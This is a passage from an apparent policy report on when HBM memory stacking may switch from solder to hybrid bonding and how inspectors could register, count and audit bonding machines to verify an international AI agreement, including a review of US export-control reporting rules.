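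Simple geometry shows why. If a manufacturer wants twice as many connections in the same area, the distance between them has to shrink by a factor of √2:

10 µm ÷ √2 ≈ 7 µm

That spacing is too fine for current solder methods, which can go down to roughly 10 µm, but easy for hybrid bonding, which TSMC already does at 6 µm. The calculation assumes that the total number of connections in the stack doubles along with the number of data lines. Many connections carry power rather than data, so the spacing might not have to shrink as much.

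A manufacturer could also keep the 10 µm spacing and double the area given to connections, which is where larger dies compete most directly with hybrid bonding. Larger dies can accommodate one doubling more easily than two because space in the package is limited. Solder methods may also improve. Bump spacing has already shrunk from about 40 µm to about 10 µm without a change of method, so today's limit may not be permanent.

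Lower energy use is another attraction. Vikas Gupta, a director at the packaging company ASE, told Semiconductor Engineering that hybrid bonding uses about a tenth as much energy per bit as current microbumps. He was presumably referring only to the connection. A memory stack also uses energy to read its cells and send data to the processor, so its total consumption would fall by much less.

Very tall stacks would bring the height problem back. According to TrendForce, Lee Kang-wook, who runs package development at SK hynix, has said that hybrid bonding will be essential for stacks of 20 dies or more. That view was reasonable under a 775 µm height limit but would be harder to defend at 1,000 µm, unless customers also want the extra connections that hybrid bonding allows.

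### Stacking memory on top of the processor

Hybrid bonding would be useful for a different reason in designs such as zHBM, which Samsung is developing. zHBM puts the memory directly above the accelerator instead of beside it, so data would travel straight down through a very large number of short connections. Wang (2026), in *Samsung eyes zHBM products from 2029 as heat remains key hurdle*, reports that Samsung expects the first products in 2029 or later. The difficulty is heat, because the memory would sit on top of the processor, which is the hottest part of the package.

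Samsung also plans a custom form of HBM in which a logic die with the customer's own computing circuits replaces the usual base die. TrendForce reports that hybrid bonding should be particularly important for this version, and that Samsung eventually wants to stack the memory dies directly on the logic.

Chinese researchers propose a similar approach, stacking older 14-nanometer logic with Chinese DRAM, to get around China's lack of advanced lithography. No Chinese foundry has shown that it can mass-produce such a chip, according to Tom's Hardware. If one succeeded, it could make AI chips that depend on hybrid bonding but contain no conventional HBM. China might then need hybrid bonders for AI chips before the large HBM makers do.

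### SK hynix

The three large memory makers are preparing for hybrid bonding at different speeds. SK hynix has the most to lose from a change, because it leads the HBM market with its current solder method. In August 2026 it was mass-producing 12-high HBM4 with this method, while customers were qualifying the 16-high version.

At Hot Chips, Jaesik Lee said that SK hynix did not expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E, so HBM5 is the earliest generation that could use it. The company's roadmap places HBM5 and HBM5E between 2029 and 2031. Lee's statement is especially credible because he was speaking about his own company's packaging and had no obvious reason to make the technology look further away to investors.

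SK hynix is still investing in hybrid bonding. In March 2026, industry sources said it had ordered its first hybrid bonding system for mass production, a combined line from Applied Materials and Besi, for about 20 billion won ($15 million). A single system seems too little to support Counterpoint Research's interpretation of the purchase as a shift toward production at scale. A company planning to convert its HBM production soon would need dozens of bonders, and one system is about what it would buy to learn how the process behaves on a real line. In April, SK hynix also received a bonder from Hanwha Semitech to evaluate.

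Reports conflict on SK hynix's progress. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has been testing 12-high samples made with hybrid bonding. *SK Hynix HBM Faces Bonding Setback Amid Micron Strike* (Hart, 2026) reports that, because of development problems, it had no such samples in production by October. Both could be true if the earlier stacks were only for internal tests. Hart's account is thinly sourced, but it fits Lee's warning that the technology would miss HBM4E.

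The company is also spending $3.87 billion on a packaging plant in Indiana, which it wants to open in 2028. If the switch to hybrid bonding comes with HBM5, the plant will probably start with solder, so its opening date is poor evidence for when the switch will happen.

### Samsung

Samsung has promoted hybrid bonding more than its rivals have and is preparing for it on a larger scale. Its planned line of about 50 bonders for memory and logic is the clearest sign that a memory maker is serious about adopting the technology. Besides the 2030 date for large-scale production, TrendForce cites a report in the Korean outlet Weekly Post that gives a 2029 target.

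Both dates would fit Feynman, the Nvidia accelerator planned after the Rubin generation. TrendForce expects Rubin Ultra to use HBM4E and considers HBM5 or custom HBM highly likely for Feynman. If Nvidia delays Feynman or chooses memory bonded with solder for it, Samsung could have a working line and no large customer.

Samsung has also been discussing new inspection machines that use ultrasound and X-rays to find voids between bonded dies, and the American company Onto Innovation has joined it in a development program. This is better evidence that Samsung is preparing for mass production than a sample at a trade fair, because a manufacturer needs such tools to find out why stacks fail.

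Hart relayed an October 2026 industry report claiming that Samsung had already sent hybrid-bonded HBM samples to customers. Nobody has confirmed the generation, the number of dies or the customers. Even if the report is accurate, customers usually test samples for a long time before ordering in volume.

The two Korean companies also presented different priorities at Hot Chips, with Samsung concentrating on turning the base die into an active logic chip and SK hynix talking mostly about packaging and heat (이, 2026, *삼성·SK, '핫칩스 2026'서 차세대 HBM 병목 다른 해법 제시*). Samsung's approach gives it another reason to adopt hybrid bonding, since a base die that does more computing has to exchange more data with the memory above it.

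### Micron

Micron has published the least about its plans. Rißka complained in *HBM der Zukunft* that Micron used Hot Chips mostly to review the history of HBM and gave no real outlook for HBM4E or HBM5.

The company has experience with the technology from its 2023 experiments, and Hart credits it with more than 180 patents in the field, but neither indicates when it will adopt hybrid bonding. Micron is also working with Nvidia on a custom version of HBM4E that moves the memory controller, the circuit that manages reads and writes, from the processor into the base die. Nvidia says this design raises bandwidth by up to 30 percent over standard HBM4E, which shows that memory makers can still improve their products in ways that do not depend on the bonding method.

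Micron had 18 percent of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, and Hart estimates SK hynix's share for the year at roughly half. If only Micron or only Samsung switched early, most of the world's HBM would therefore still be bonded with solder.

### Three years of forecasts

The expected date has moved back repeatedly. The table lists what companies and analysts predicted, in order.

| Forecast from | Date | Predicted start of hybrid bonding in HBM |
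|---|---|---|
| Samsung's head of DRAM | October 2023 | HBM4, by 2025 |
| Samsung | May 2025 | HBM4 |
| Semiconductor Engineering | 2025 | Perhaps HBM4E, with mass adoption in HBM5 |
| Lee Kang-wook, SK hynix | Reported April 2026 | Essential from 20-high stacks |
| Industry forecasts relayed by TrendForce | July 2026 | 16-high HBM4E at the earliest |
| Head of research at SEMES | July 2026 | Real use from HBM5 or later |
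| Samsung's internal view, relayed by TrendForce | July 2026 | Large-scale production around 2030 |
| Jaesik Lee, SK hynix | August 2026 | HBM5 at the earliest |
| Zhang and colleagues | October 2026 | 2029 at the earliest, if at all |

The oldest entry comes from eeNews Europe's *JEDEC preps finalization of HBM4 standard*. SangJoon Hwang, who then led Samsung's DRAM team, named hybrid copper bonding among the technologies the company was preparing for HBM4. Hwang also mentioned a film used in thermocompression bonding, so this was not a firm promise to abandon solder. Samsung made a firmer public commitment in May 2025, which turned out to be wrong.

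The new height limit doesn't seem to explain that mistake, though Tom's Hardware blames it. JEDEC had already published the HBM4 standard in April, and Samsung had helped write it, so when the company made its commitment, it knew it could build 16-high stacks with solder. It may have hoped that better cooling would win customers anyway, or that a new method would help it catch up with SK hynix. Either way, a memory maker's public statement about its next product was a poor guide to what it would sell a year later.

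SK hynix's forecasts have been more accurate. In late 2024 it announced that it would build 16-high HBM3E with its existing solder method and develop hybrid bonding as a backup, according to TechPowerUp. Two years later, hybrid bonding was still the backup. Its forecasts also suited its interests, because it was beating its competitors with solder.

Besi, which sells hybrid bonding machines, expects memory makers to adopt the technology over the next two years. That could be right if it means trial lines and small early orders, but as a forecast of volume production it conflicts with what SK hynix and Samsung expect. SEMES also hopes to sell hybrid bonders, yet the head of its research institute, quoted by 권, named HBM5 rather than an earlier generation. This more cautious view deserves more weight because it runs against SEMES's commercial interest.

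In October 2023, Samsung's head of DRAM forecast a first product in 2025, about two years ahead. By July 2026, the company reportedly expected large-scale production around 2030, almost four years ahead and about five years later than the earlier target. That gap somewhat overstates the delay because it compares a first product with production at scale, but even a first product in 2028 would be three years late.

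The forecasts have mostly been too early, for a reason that still applies. Forecasters estimated when solder would no longer fit under the height limit, but memory makers and their customers set that limit together and could raise it instead of paying for a difficult new process. Solder methods also kept improving, which is easy to underestimate when a new technology gets most of the attention.

Today's forecasts have somewhat better evidence behind them. Samsung is preparing a production line, several suppliers have machines in customer tests, and the growing number of connections is making solder harder to use, a problem that taller stacks would not solve. It is therefore reasonable to guess that large-scale use will begin with HBM5 in 2029 or 2030. A delay is still more likely than an early start, especially if JEDEC settles on a height limit near 1,000 µm. The first HBM5 products could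 also ship with solder, as HBM4 did, leaving hybrid bonding for HBM5E or for custom stacks that only a few customers buy.

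## What inspectors could check

Inspectors could keep a register of every hybrid bonder sold and visit plants to confirm that each machine is where its owner declared it. They could also compare the number of dies a machine places with the dies a plant receives and the stacks it ships, and examine sample chips to see how the manufacturer joined the dies. A plant under all four checks would have trouble hiding much production, but none of the checks would directly find an unregistered machine.

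### Existing proposals cover chips and data centers

The published proposals do not address bonders specifically, so this scheme extends methods that researchers proposed for AI chips, data centers and chip factories.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose a central register in which data center operators list their AI chips and the chips' locations, and update the entries after each sale. Inspectors would visit the data centers and look for a random sample of the listed chips. Scher and Thiergart rate the register as highly feasible and think it could be ready in less than a year. They also suggest registering and inspecting the main chip factories, which they think is manageable because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips.

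*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, including visits to chip factories to establish how many chips they produce.

| Check | Published proposal | Extension to hybrid bonders |
|---|---|---|
| Register | AI chips and their locations | Bonders and their locations |
| Site visits | Look for a random sample of declared chips | Look for declared bonders |
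| Production records | Establish how many chips a factory makes | Compare placements with dies and stacks |
| Chip samples | Test finished chips for agreed security features | Examine the joints between dies |

All four checks need the consent of the country under inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls such methods cooperative and distinguishes them from unilateral ones, such as satellite images and espionage. A government can block a cooperative check by refusing entry, but the refusal is informative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation of its procedures, and that inspectors could presume it hides something worse, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

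### A register of every machine sold

Each bonder maker would report the serial number, model, buyer, delivery address and delivery date of every machine. For an integrated system, it would also report how many bonders are inside. Owners would separately declare the machines they have and report when they move, sell or scrap one. Inspectors would compare the two lists and ask about any machine that appears on only one.

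The comparison would reveal little about Samsung's purchases from its own subsidiary, because the two companies have reason to protect each other.

The register has to record the stage each order has reached. Customers have ordered 215 bonders from Besi, but Besi has not delivered them all, so an inspector who expected to find all 215 in customers' plants would find dozens of false discrepancies.

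Inspectors could also use customs and payment records for comparison. Wasil and colleagues suggest using both to follow AI hardware, and point to Blue Lantern, a US State Department program that tracks exported defense equipment. Its officials check a transaction before issuing a license, before shipment, and after delivery. Governments could check bonder sales at the same points. Customs data alone would be less helpful, because customs codes group bonders with many other chipmaking machines.

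The largest gap is domestic supply. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that customs data would miss chips that a country makes for itself. Customs data would also miss bonders sold within a country, such as by a Chinese toolmaker to a Chinese memory plant, so inspectors would depend on access to the toolmaker.

Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical equipment, such as EUV lithography machines, could probably prevent covert chip production for years. There is less reason for confidence about tracking hybrid bonders, because they have more potential suppliers and memory makers can still use solder instead.

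### How many machines inspectors should visit

During a visit, inspectors would read each machine's serial number and compare it with the register. They could save time by checking a random sample, as Scher and Thiergart propose for chips in data centers. But sampling works poorly when a single missing machine matters.

Suppose that Besi has delivered all 215 bonders and that inspectors check 43 of them, a fifth of the fleet. If one machine is missing, the chance that it is in the sample is 43 ÷ 215, or 20 percent. If five are missing, inspectors fail only when all five are among the 172 machines they did not choose. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

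1 − (172/215 × 171/214 × 170/213 × 169/212 × 168/211) ≈ 68 percent

| Machines checked | Chance of finding the only missing machine | Chance of finding at least one of five missing machines |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 20% | 68% |
| 96 | 45% | 95% |
| 205 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 215 | 100% | 100% |

Repeated visits make detection more likely. If inspectors drew a new sample of 43 machines every quarter and the missing machines stayed missing, they would have a 59 percent chance of discovering within a year that one machine was missing. If five were missing, the chance would be 99 percent. A violator could still use one missing bonder for a long time before inspectors noticed.

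Inspectors have little reason to accept those odds, because they could check every machine. At ten machines a day, one team would need about 22 working days to check 215 machines, plus travel time. About 60 hybrid bonders are in a single TSMC plant, which would reduce the travel. The Besi chief executive's rule of thumb for memory and logic implies a larger fleet of 650 to 750 machines, which one team could check in 65 to 75 working days. Inspectors who check AI chips have to sample, because there are millions of chips.

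Machines can also be moved between visits. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras and perimeter controls for data centers, and inspectors could likewise put cameras at the doors of a bonding hall. Seals on the machines would show whether someone had moved or opened one. Technicians have to open bonders for maintenance, so inspectors would need to be present for that work or replace the seals afterwards.

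Checking every registered bonder, however often, cannot reveal unregistered ones. If a country has ten unregistered bonders, inspectors who find all 215 registered machines in place will still have found none of the ten.

### Comparing placements with dies and stacks

A registered bonder may be exactly where it should be and still make undeclared stacks. To catch this, inspectors would compare the machine's production records with what enters and leaves the plant, much as an auditor compares a shop's sales with its purchases and stock. Every placement on a memory line should belong to a stack that the plant can account for:

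placements = hybrid-bonded layers per stack × (stacks shipped + stacks scrapped + stacks in storage) + placements for tests and unfinished stacks

For example, a bonder that places 500 dies an hour for half the hours in a month makes about 182,500 placements. If the plant declares 5,000 good 20-high stacks and 3,500 failed ones, with none in storage and every layer hybrid-bonded, those stacks account for 8,500 × 20 = 170,000 placements. The remaining 12,500 are unexplained and would be enough for 625 stacks, or about 78 accelerators with eight stacks each.

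The gap may have an innocent cause. Engineers place test dies when they calibrate a machine, and they may abandon a stack after a bad joint. Inspectors would have to agree with each plant on how large a gap is normal. In this example the gap is about 7 percent, which would be tolerable in many accounting systems. Over a year, though, it would be enough for about 940 accelerators from one slow bonder, or about 47,000 from a line of 50 such bonders.

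The count of incoming dies narrows the uncertainty. If the memory factory reports how many tested dies it sent, inspectors can compare that number with the number of placements plus any dies the bonding plant rejected or stored. The comparison is more reliable when a different company keeps each record. Samsung both makes and stacks its memory dies, so inspectors would want to count wafers themselves at some point between the two plants.

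A plant could understate its yield, so inspectors would also have to count the scrapped stacks and watch the plant destroy them. These checks are simple but have to happen regularly.

The plant produces all these records itself, so they may be false even if they agree with each other. Baker and colleagues propose separate sensors for AI data centers, examined by both sides, that would measure things like power use without relying on the operator's computers. A similar sensor on a bonder might count the movements of the bond head. No one appears to have built one for this purpose, and a manufacturer that must place dies to within 0.1 µm would object to any attachment that might add vibration or dust.

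For wafer-to-wafer bonders, inspectors would compare wafer pairs instead of single dies. This would make the arithmetic easier, but each unexplained pair could contain hundreds of joined dies.

### Examining finished chips

Inspectors can cut through a finished stack and look at it under an electron microscope to learn how the manufacturer joined two dies. A microbump shows up as a layer of solder, and a good hybrid bond shows up as continuous copper. An X-ray may reveal solder bumps without destroying the stack.

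Scher and Thiergart propose testing finished chips for a different reason, to check that they contain any security features an agreement requires. Inspectors would examine joints to test what a plant declares about its process and to learn how many layers in each stack are hybrid-bonded, a number they need in order to compare placements.

How many stacks inspectors need to sample depends on how much cheating they want to detect. Suppose a plant declares that it uses only solder, but 5 percent of its stacks contain hybrid bonds. A random sample of 59 stacks has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of these. If the share is only 1 percent, inspectors need 299 stacks for the same chance. A large plant could easily spare that many, but inspectors would have to choose the stacks themselves.

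Samples from a declared plant cannot include chips that the plant has hidden, and inspectors cannot tell from a joint which machine made it. But if intelligence officers obtained an accelerator from an unmonitored site and found hybrid-bonded memory that matched no declared product, they would have strong evidence of undeclared production. They would also know to look for a hybrid bonding line.

### Why finding a hybrid bonder proves little

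The presence of a hybrid bonder is poor evidence of a violation. The same tool may make parts for server processors or for accelerators, and even the accelerator production may be fully declared.

The problem gets worse when violations are rare. Suppose 50 sites have hybrid bonders and one of them secretly makes memory for AI chips. If inspectors suspect every site, they are wrong about 49 of them. A records check that catches 90 percent of violators but flags 10 percent of honest sites would flag about five honest sites on average. A flagged site would have only about a 16 percent chance of being the violator.

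If inspectors applied a second check of the same quality, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, a site that failed both would be the violator about 62 percent of the time, but the violator would fail both only 81 percent of the time. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why Harack and colleagues argue that verification usually needs a combination of imperfect tools. The tools should draw on different evidence, because two checks of the same plant's books are likely to make the same mistakes.

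False alarms do harm beyond wasting inspectors' time. A company that repeatedly has to prove its innocence will resist the system, and a government may accuse its rival of using inspections to collect industrial secrets. After many false alarms, officials may also dismiss a real alarm.

For now, almost any hybrid bonder an inspector finds is either running trials or making something other than HBM. Finding one will become somewhat better evidence of HBM production if memory makers switch to hybrid bonding, since most of the machines may then be used to make memory. Even then, inspectors would have to tell undeclared stacks from declared ones.

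### Which records would separate the uses

To decide whether a product matters, inspectors could begin with records that reveal little about it and ask for more only if the answer is still unclear.

| Record | What it helps to separate | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dies placed at each position on a wafer | Tall memory stacks from most logic products | Little beyond the number of layers |
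| Type, thickness and source of incoming dies | Memory from logic | Suppliers and purchase volumes |
| Electrical test results | Memory from logic, and good stacks from failed ones | Yield |
| Contents of the finished package | Most accelerators from most server processors | Unreleased designs |
| Customer and delivery address | Chips for AI data centers from chips for other buyers | Customer lists and order sizes |

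The best first check is probably the number of dies placed at each position. To add cache to a processor, a manufacturer places one die, or a few, on top of another. To build a 16-high memory stack entirely without solder, it places sixteen similar dies in the same spot. A counter could record this difference without revealing the circuit design. It could not distinguish cache from memory that is hybrid-bonded only in pairs, because each position would receive one die, as it does for cache. In that case, inspectors would have to look at the dies themselves.

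It is harder to tell an accelerator from a server processor. Both may have logic dies stacked on other logic dies, and they may pass through the same bonder in the same week. The finished package is more informative because most major accelerators contain HBM, unlike most server processors. However, another company may assemble the package weeks later in a different country, so inspectors would need a record that links each bonded die to its final package.

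The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules for chips, has faced a similar problem. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a customer's contract may forbid a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, from analyzing the design file. Even with the file, a foundry may find it hard to judge how powerful the chip will be. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may not know what products its dies end up in. BIS therefore chose the manufacturing process and the number of transistors in the package as its measures, because companies can check them more easily.

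Checking transistor counts instead of design files reveals less confidential information, but it distinguishes AI chips from other chips less accurately. A large server processor can have as many transistors as an AI accelerator.

Harack and colleagues call the general difficulty the transparency-security tradeoff, because a state may feel less secure after revealing the information needed to show compliance. For bonders, much of the sensitive information is commercial. Competitors can infer a memory maker's production costs from its yield, and a list of its customers' orders may reveal a product months before launch. Chips for military or intelligence customers would raise harder problems.

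Software could check a plant's records and give inspectors only the result. Harack and colleagues propose a data center, verified by all sides, where software could examine confidential information about AI computations without revealing it. The same idea could work for bonders. Plants would submit their placement logs and their records of die deliveries and shipments, and inspectors would learn only whether the totals agree within the permitted gap. This would keep yields and customer names confidential. Inspectors would still need to count some dies and stacks themselves, because the method would not help if a plant submitted false records.

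### Looking for machines that nobody registered

Inspectors need evidence from outside the register to find an unregistered bonder. Baker and colleagues distinguish verifying declared computing from searching for undeclared computing, and the same distinction is useful for bonders. Three of the six layers of verification they describe depend on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. They consider these methods relatively ready to use because none requires new technology. Their effectiveness is uncertain, however, and depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are, and how well they can lie.

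Baker and colleagues had in mind the use of thousands of AI chips for months, but a secret bonding line would have some of the same weaknesses. It would need engineers for polishing, cleaning, bonding and testing, and people to supply and maintain the equipment. However, many of them might not realize anything was wrong, since a technician has no reason to know whether a machine is on an international register. Inspectors could help by making the register's seals visible and telling staff what a missing seal means.

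Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined government could prevent employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews. An agreement could require these interviews at bonder makers and memory factories as well as at bonding plants. Staff at a bonder maker might know about an unreported sale even if no one at the buyer would talk.

Inspectors could also track the supply of memory dies, since even one hidden bonder could need well over a thousand memory wafers a month. They could compare the number of wafers that each memory factory processes with the number of dies it sends to declared customers. An unexplained loss of wafers would show inspectors where to look, even if they didn't already know about the bonder. It would not prove that a hidden bonder exists, since the dies might have gone into ordinary memory products. The comparison would also detect memory stacked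 with solder, which a register of hybrid bonders would miss.

Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade verification. The cost of buying and running a bonder would probably constrain such a state less than the supply of good memory dies and the number of people who must keep the secret.

### What chip packagers must report under US rules

Companies that package advanced chips already give information to customers and governments under US export rules. BIS designed these rules to keep AI chips away from China and other countries of concern, not to count the world's production, but they are the closest thing in force to a reporting system for this part of the industry.

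The January 2025 rule covers logic chips from 16- or 14-nanometer processes and anything more advanced. When a foundry or packager wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that it is an AI chip for data centers and therefore subject to the license requirements for those chips. A company can overcome the presumption in one of three ways under that rule:

- The chip's designer is on a US list of approved designers or meets the conditions for an "authorized" designer.
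- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and certain other countries, and attests that the chip is below the limit.
- A packager on a US list of approved companies makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package or, if the package contains no HBM, 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS lets companies estimate the number by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimeter. For example, 400 square millimeters of logic at 100 million transistors per square millimeter gives 40 billion.

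The packager therefore has to know roughly how much logic is in the package and whether it contains HBM, both of which would also interest an inspector. The attestation does not cover how the dies were joined or which machine joined them. BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* lists the approved packagers, including Amkor, ASE, Intel and Samsung.

The January 2025 rule also requires quarterly reports, but from foundries rather than packagers. BIS reasoned that the few foundries able to make such chips could report on a much larger number of designers and packagers. Each report names the designer and its products, gives model numbers if the foundry knows them, and states how many chips the foundry sold that quarter. It also includes a form on which the foundry records its checks of the customer.

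These reports leave out most of the chips that matter for an AI agreement. They cover authorized designers but not approved ones, and the original list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon. BIS considered these companies low-risk because it had already vetted them. Leaving them out makes sense for export control, but an inspector counting the world's accelerators would start with them.

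Coverage may shrink further, because each designer that wins approval drops out of the quarterly reports. Designers based in Taiwan and certain other places can currently count as authorized without applying for approval, as long as neither they nor a parent company is located in China or another arms-embargoed country. That arrangement was due to end in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31. After that, a designer must have applied for approval to count as authorized, and that status lasts only 180 days.

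### The November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) announced another rule on November 15, mainly to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. It took effect on November 19, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Packagers' attestations now count in fewer cases. The new limits apply to designers located in China, Russia, other countries of concern, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, and to designers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these countries. 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that neither the foundry's attestation nor the packager's can now overcome the presumption for such a designer. It can be overcome only if the designer itself is approved or authorized.

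이 reports that smaller chip designers had relied on these attestations, and that six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean. The Korean companies may lose business as a result. The change is meant to prevent Chinese firms from ordering advanced chips through companies they set up elsewhere. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes it as giving the US government more oversight of designers who use factories in third countries.

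A packager can measure a package but may not know who ultimately owns the company that ordered it, a weakness that would also affect an AI agreement. BIS sensibly requires approval of the designer, which moves the investigation of ownership to officials who may have better information. The drawback is that BIS relies less on what the packager can observe directly.

The same rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million on the measure BIS uses, or roughly 750 H100s at about 16,000 each. Morrison Foerster notes that this new control does not cover HBM as a separate item. It concerns how data centers use finished accelerators, and would not give inspectors a count of memory stacks.

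### How far this is from treaty verification

The US rules do not require memory makers to declare how many HBM stacks they make. The attestations cover logic chips, and of the three largest HBM makers, only Samsung was on the original list of approved packagers. SK hynix and Micron could move all their HBM production to hybrid bonding without changing any attestation under the January 2025 rule. BIS restricts HBM exports under separate controls, but export licenses do not cover stacks that stay in the country where they were made.

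An attestation also rests on the company's own word. BIS looks at a packager's record before adding it to the list, and it can consider whether an on-site review is necessary and remove companies that mislead it. These are useful incentives, but weaker than having inspectors regularly count machines and stacks.

The rules work only for companies that need what the United States can withhold. Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* describes the Chinese packager Tongfu, which has a permanent license to use AMD's packaging technology for any customer at plants in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia. The foundation considers Tongfu beyond the reach of the current US system. Tongfu's absence from the approved list may discourage some foreign customers, but Washington cannot learn from the list how many packages Tongfu makes. An agreement would have to bring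 such plants into the reporting system with China's consent.

China would want to check production in the United States and Taiwan in return, but it cannot use reports to BIS for this because they go only to the US government. An agreement would need to give both sides access to the same kinds of evidence about each other, probably through an international body that could keep commercial information confidential.

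The export rules change too often to support a long agreement, because inspectors who compare production over many years need definitions that stay the same. BIS issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, announced in May 2025 that it would abandon the system, and formally removed it in November 2026 without ever having enforced it. BIS also moved the deadline for designers by more than eight months.

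Some of the paperwork could still be useful. The quarterly form for foundries already links a designer, a product and a quantity. An agreement could extend it to every designer and to HBM makers, and add the number of stacks, the bonding method and the serial numbers of the bonders. Most manufacturers probably have this information already. It would be harder to persuade governments to let foreign inspectors compare the forms with what is in the plants.

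## When the switch would change the inspectors' work

Inspectors would have to keep monitoring solder equipment for years after memory makers adopt hybrid bonding, because a violator could keep building HBM with solder. Older memory makes an accelerator slower at some tasks, but enough of these accelerators could still exceed any training limit proposed so far. A register of hybrid bonders is still worth starting early, mainly because it would cost little.

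### Three dates that forecasts run together

When forecasters say that HBM will switch to hybrid bonding, they may mean any of three events:

- A memory maker sells its first hybrid-bonded HBM, perhaps in one version for one customer.
- Most new HBM leaves the factory with hybrid bonds.
- Stacks with microbumps stop mattering to an agreement, because nobody could use them to build a dangerous cluster in secret.

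These events could be years apart. In April 2026, Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Launch HBM5 in 2029... Full-Scale Adoption of Hybrid Bonding* relayed a Counterpoint Research forecast in which the launch of HBM5 and the full adoption of hybrid bonding happen together. But according to Korean reports relayed by TrendForce, Samsung is preparing HBM5 in stacks of 12, 16 and 20 dies, with mass production expected around 2028. Memory makers can already build 12-die and 16-die stacks with solder, so Samsung could use hybrid bonding only for the 20-die stacks, or for none of them at first. Mujtaba's *Work on Next-Gen HBM5 & HBM6 Memory Is Already Underway* lists HBM5 with microbumps and HBM6 as the first generation without them.

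New factories will also keep solder in use. On November 12, 2026, Samsung broke ground on an HBM packaging plant in Onyang, South Korea, with about 31,000 square meters of clean room. 이 reports that Samsung moved the opening forward by a year, to June 2028. Since the company reportedly expects large-scale hybrid bonding only around 2030, the plant will probably start with solder. Samsung would then have little reason to scrap the machines after only two years.

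Samsung has roughly 30 percent of the HBM market, so if it alone switched all its production, about 30 percent of new stacks would be hybrid-bonded.

Inspectors could measure this share instead of relying on forecasts. Semiconductor Engineering describes software that traces every die in a stack back to its wafer lot and its alignment during bonding. With access to such records, inspectors could work out how much of the declared output is hybrid-bonded, but they would learn nothing about undeclared output.

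### Why 30 percent coverage may catch nothing

Suppose that 30 percent of new stacks are hybrid-bonded and that inspectors monitor only hybrid bonders. They would cover 30 percent of honest manufacturers' output but possibly none of a violator's, because a government that wants to hide production will choose a method that nobody monitors, and solder is a proven one. If the hybrid-bonded share rose to 90 percent, inspectors would cover 90 percent of honest output, but the violator could still avoid monitoring by using solder.

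A violator would not need much solder equipment. The memory for 1,000 accelerators, each with eight 12-high stacks, contains 96,000 dies. If 60 percent of the stacks work, the violator would have to place 160,000 dies. One thermocompression bonder that places 500 dies an hour, the low end of the available estimates, could do this in 320 hours, or about two weeks of continuous running. At 400 good dies per wafer, the dies would come from about 400 memory wafers.

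The switch would make solder machines easier to get. At the speeds estimated for each type, 50 hybrid bonders would replace between 25 and 200 thermocompression bonders. Memory makers could sell the old machines to companies that package other chips, and some might go missing in the process. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor solder equipment more closely during the switch than before it.

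Large amounts of solder-bonded memory have also already left the factory. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million Samsung stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. Huawei has probably used many of those stacks since. Buyers can also recover stacks from finished chips. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to simple processors so that customers in China could remove it.

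To find these stacks, inspectors would need inventory audits and records of who stores which components, since monitoring bonders would not help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes both for the chip supply chain. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also forbids owners from salvaging parts from retired AI chips without permission.

Monitoring hybrid bonders would still make cheating harder. Once a plant has converted completely, the easiest way to cheat is to make extra stacks on its declared machines, but inspectors could notice this by comparing placements with shipments. To avoid detection, the violator would have to keep or rebuild a solder line somewhere else.

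### What older memory costs in bandwidth, capacity and power

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives the specifications of each HBM generation up to HBM4. Mujtaba lists projected figures for HBM5 and HBM6, which may change.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack | Maximum capacity per stack | How the dies are joined |
|---|---|---|---|
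| HBM3 (2022) | 819 GB/s | 24 GB | Microbumps |
| HBM3E (2023) | 1,254 GB/s | 48 GB | Microbumps |
| HBM4 (2026) | 2,048 GB/s | 64 GB | Microbumps |
| HBM5 (projected) | 4,000 GB/s | 80 GB | Microbumps |
| HBM6 (projected) | 8,000 GB/s | 96 to 120 GB | Copper to copper |

Products often hold less than the maximum. For example, SK hynix's 16-high HBM4 has 48 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*.

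Bandwidth is the largest loss. Eight stacks of HBM3E deliver about 10 terabytes per second, and eight stacks of HBM6 would deliver 64, so a violator would need more than six of the older accelerators to match the bandwidth of a single new one. The difference in memory capacity is smaller, at 2 to 2.5 times. Hybrid bonding would account for only part of either difference, since each generation also brings better memory dies and faster signals.

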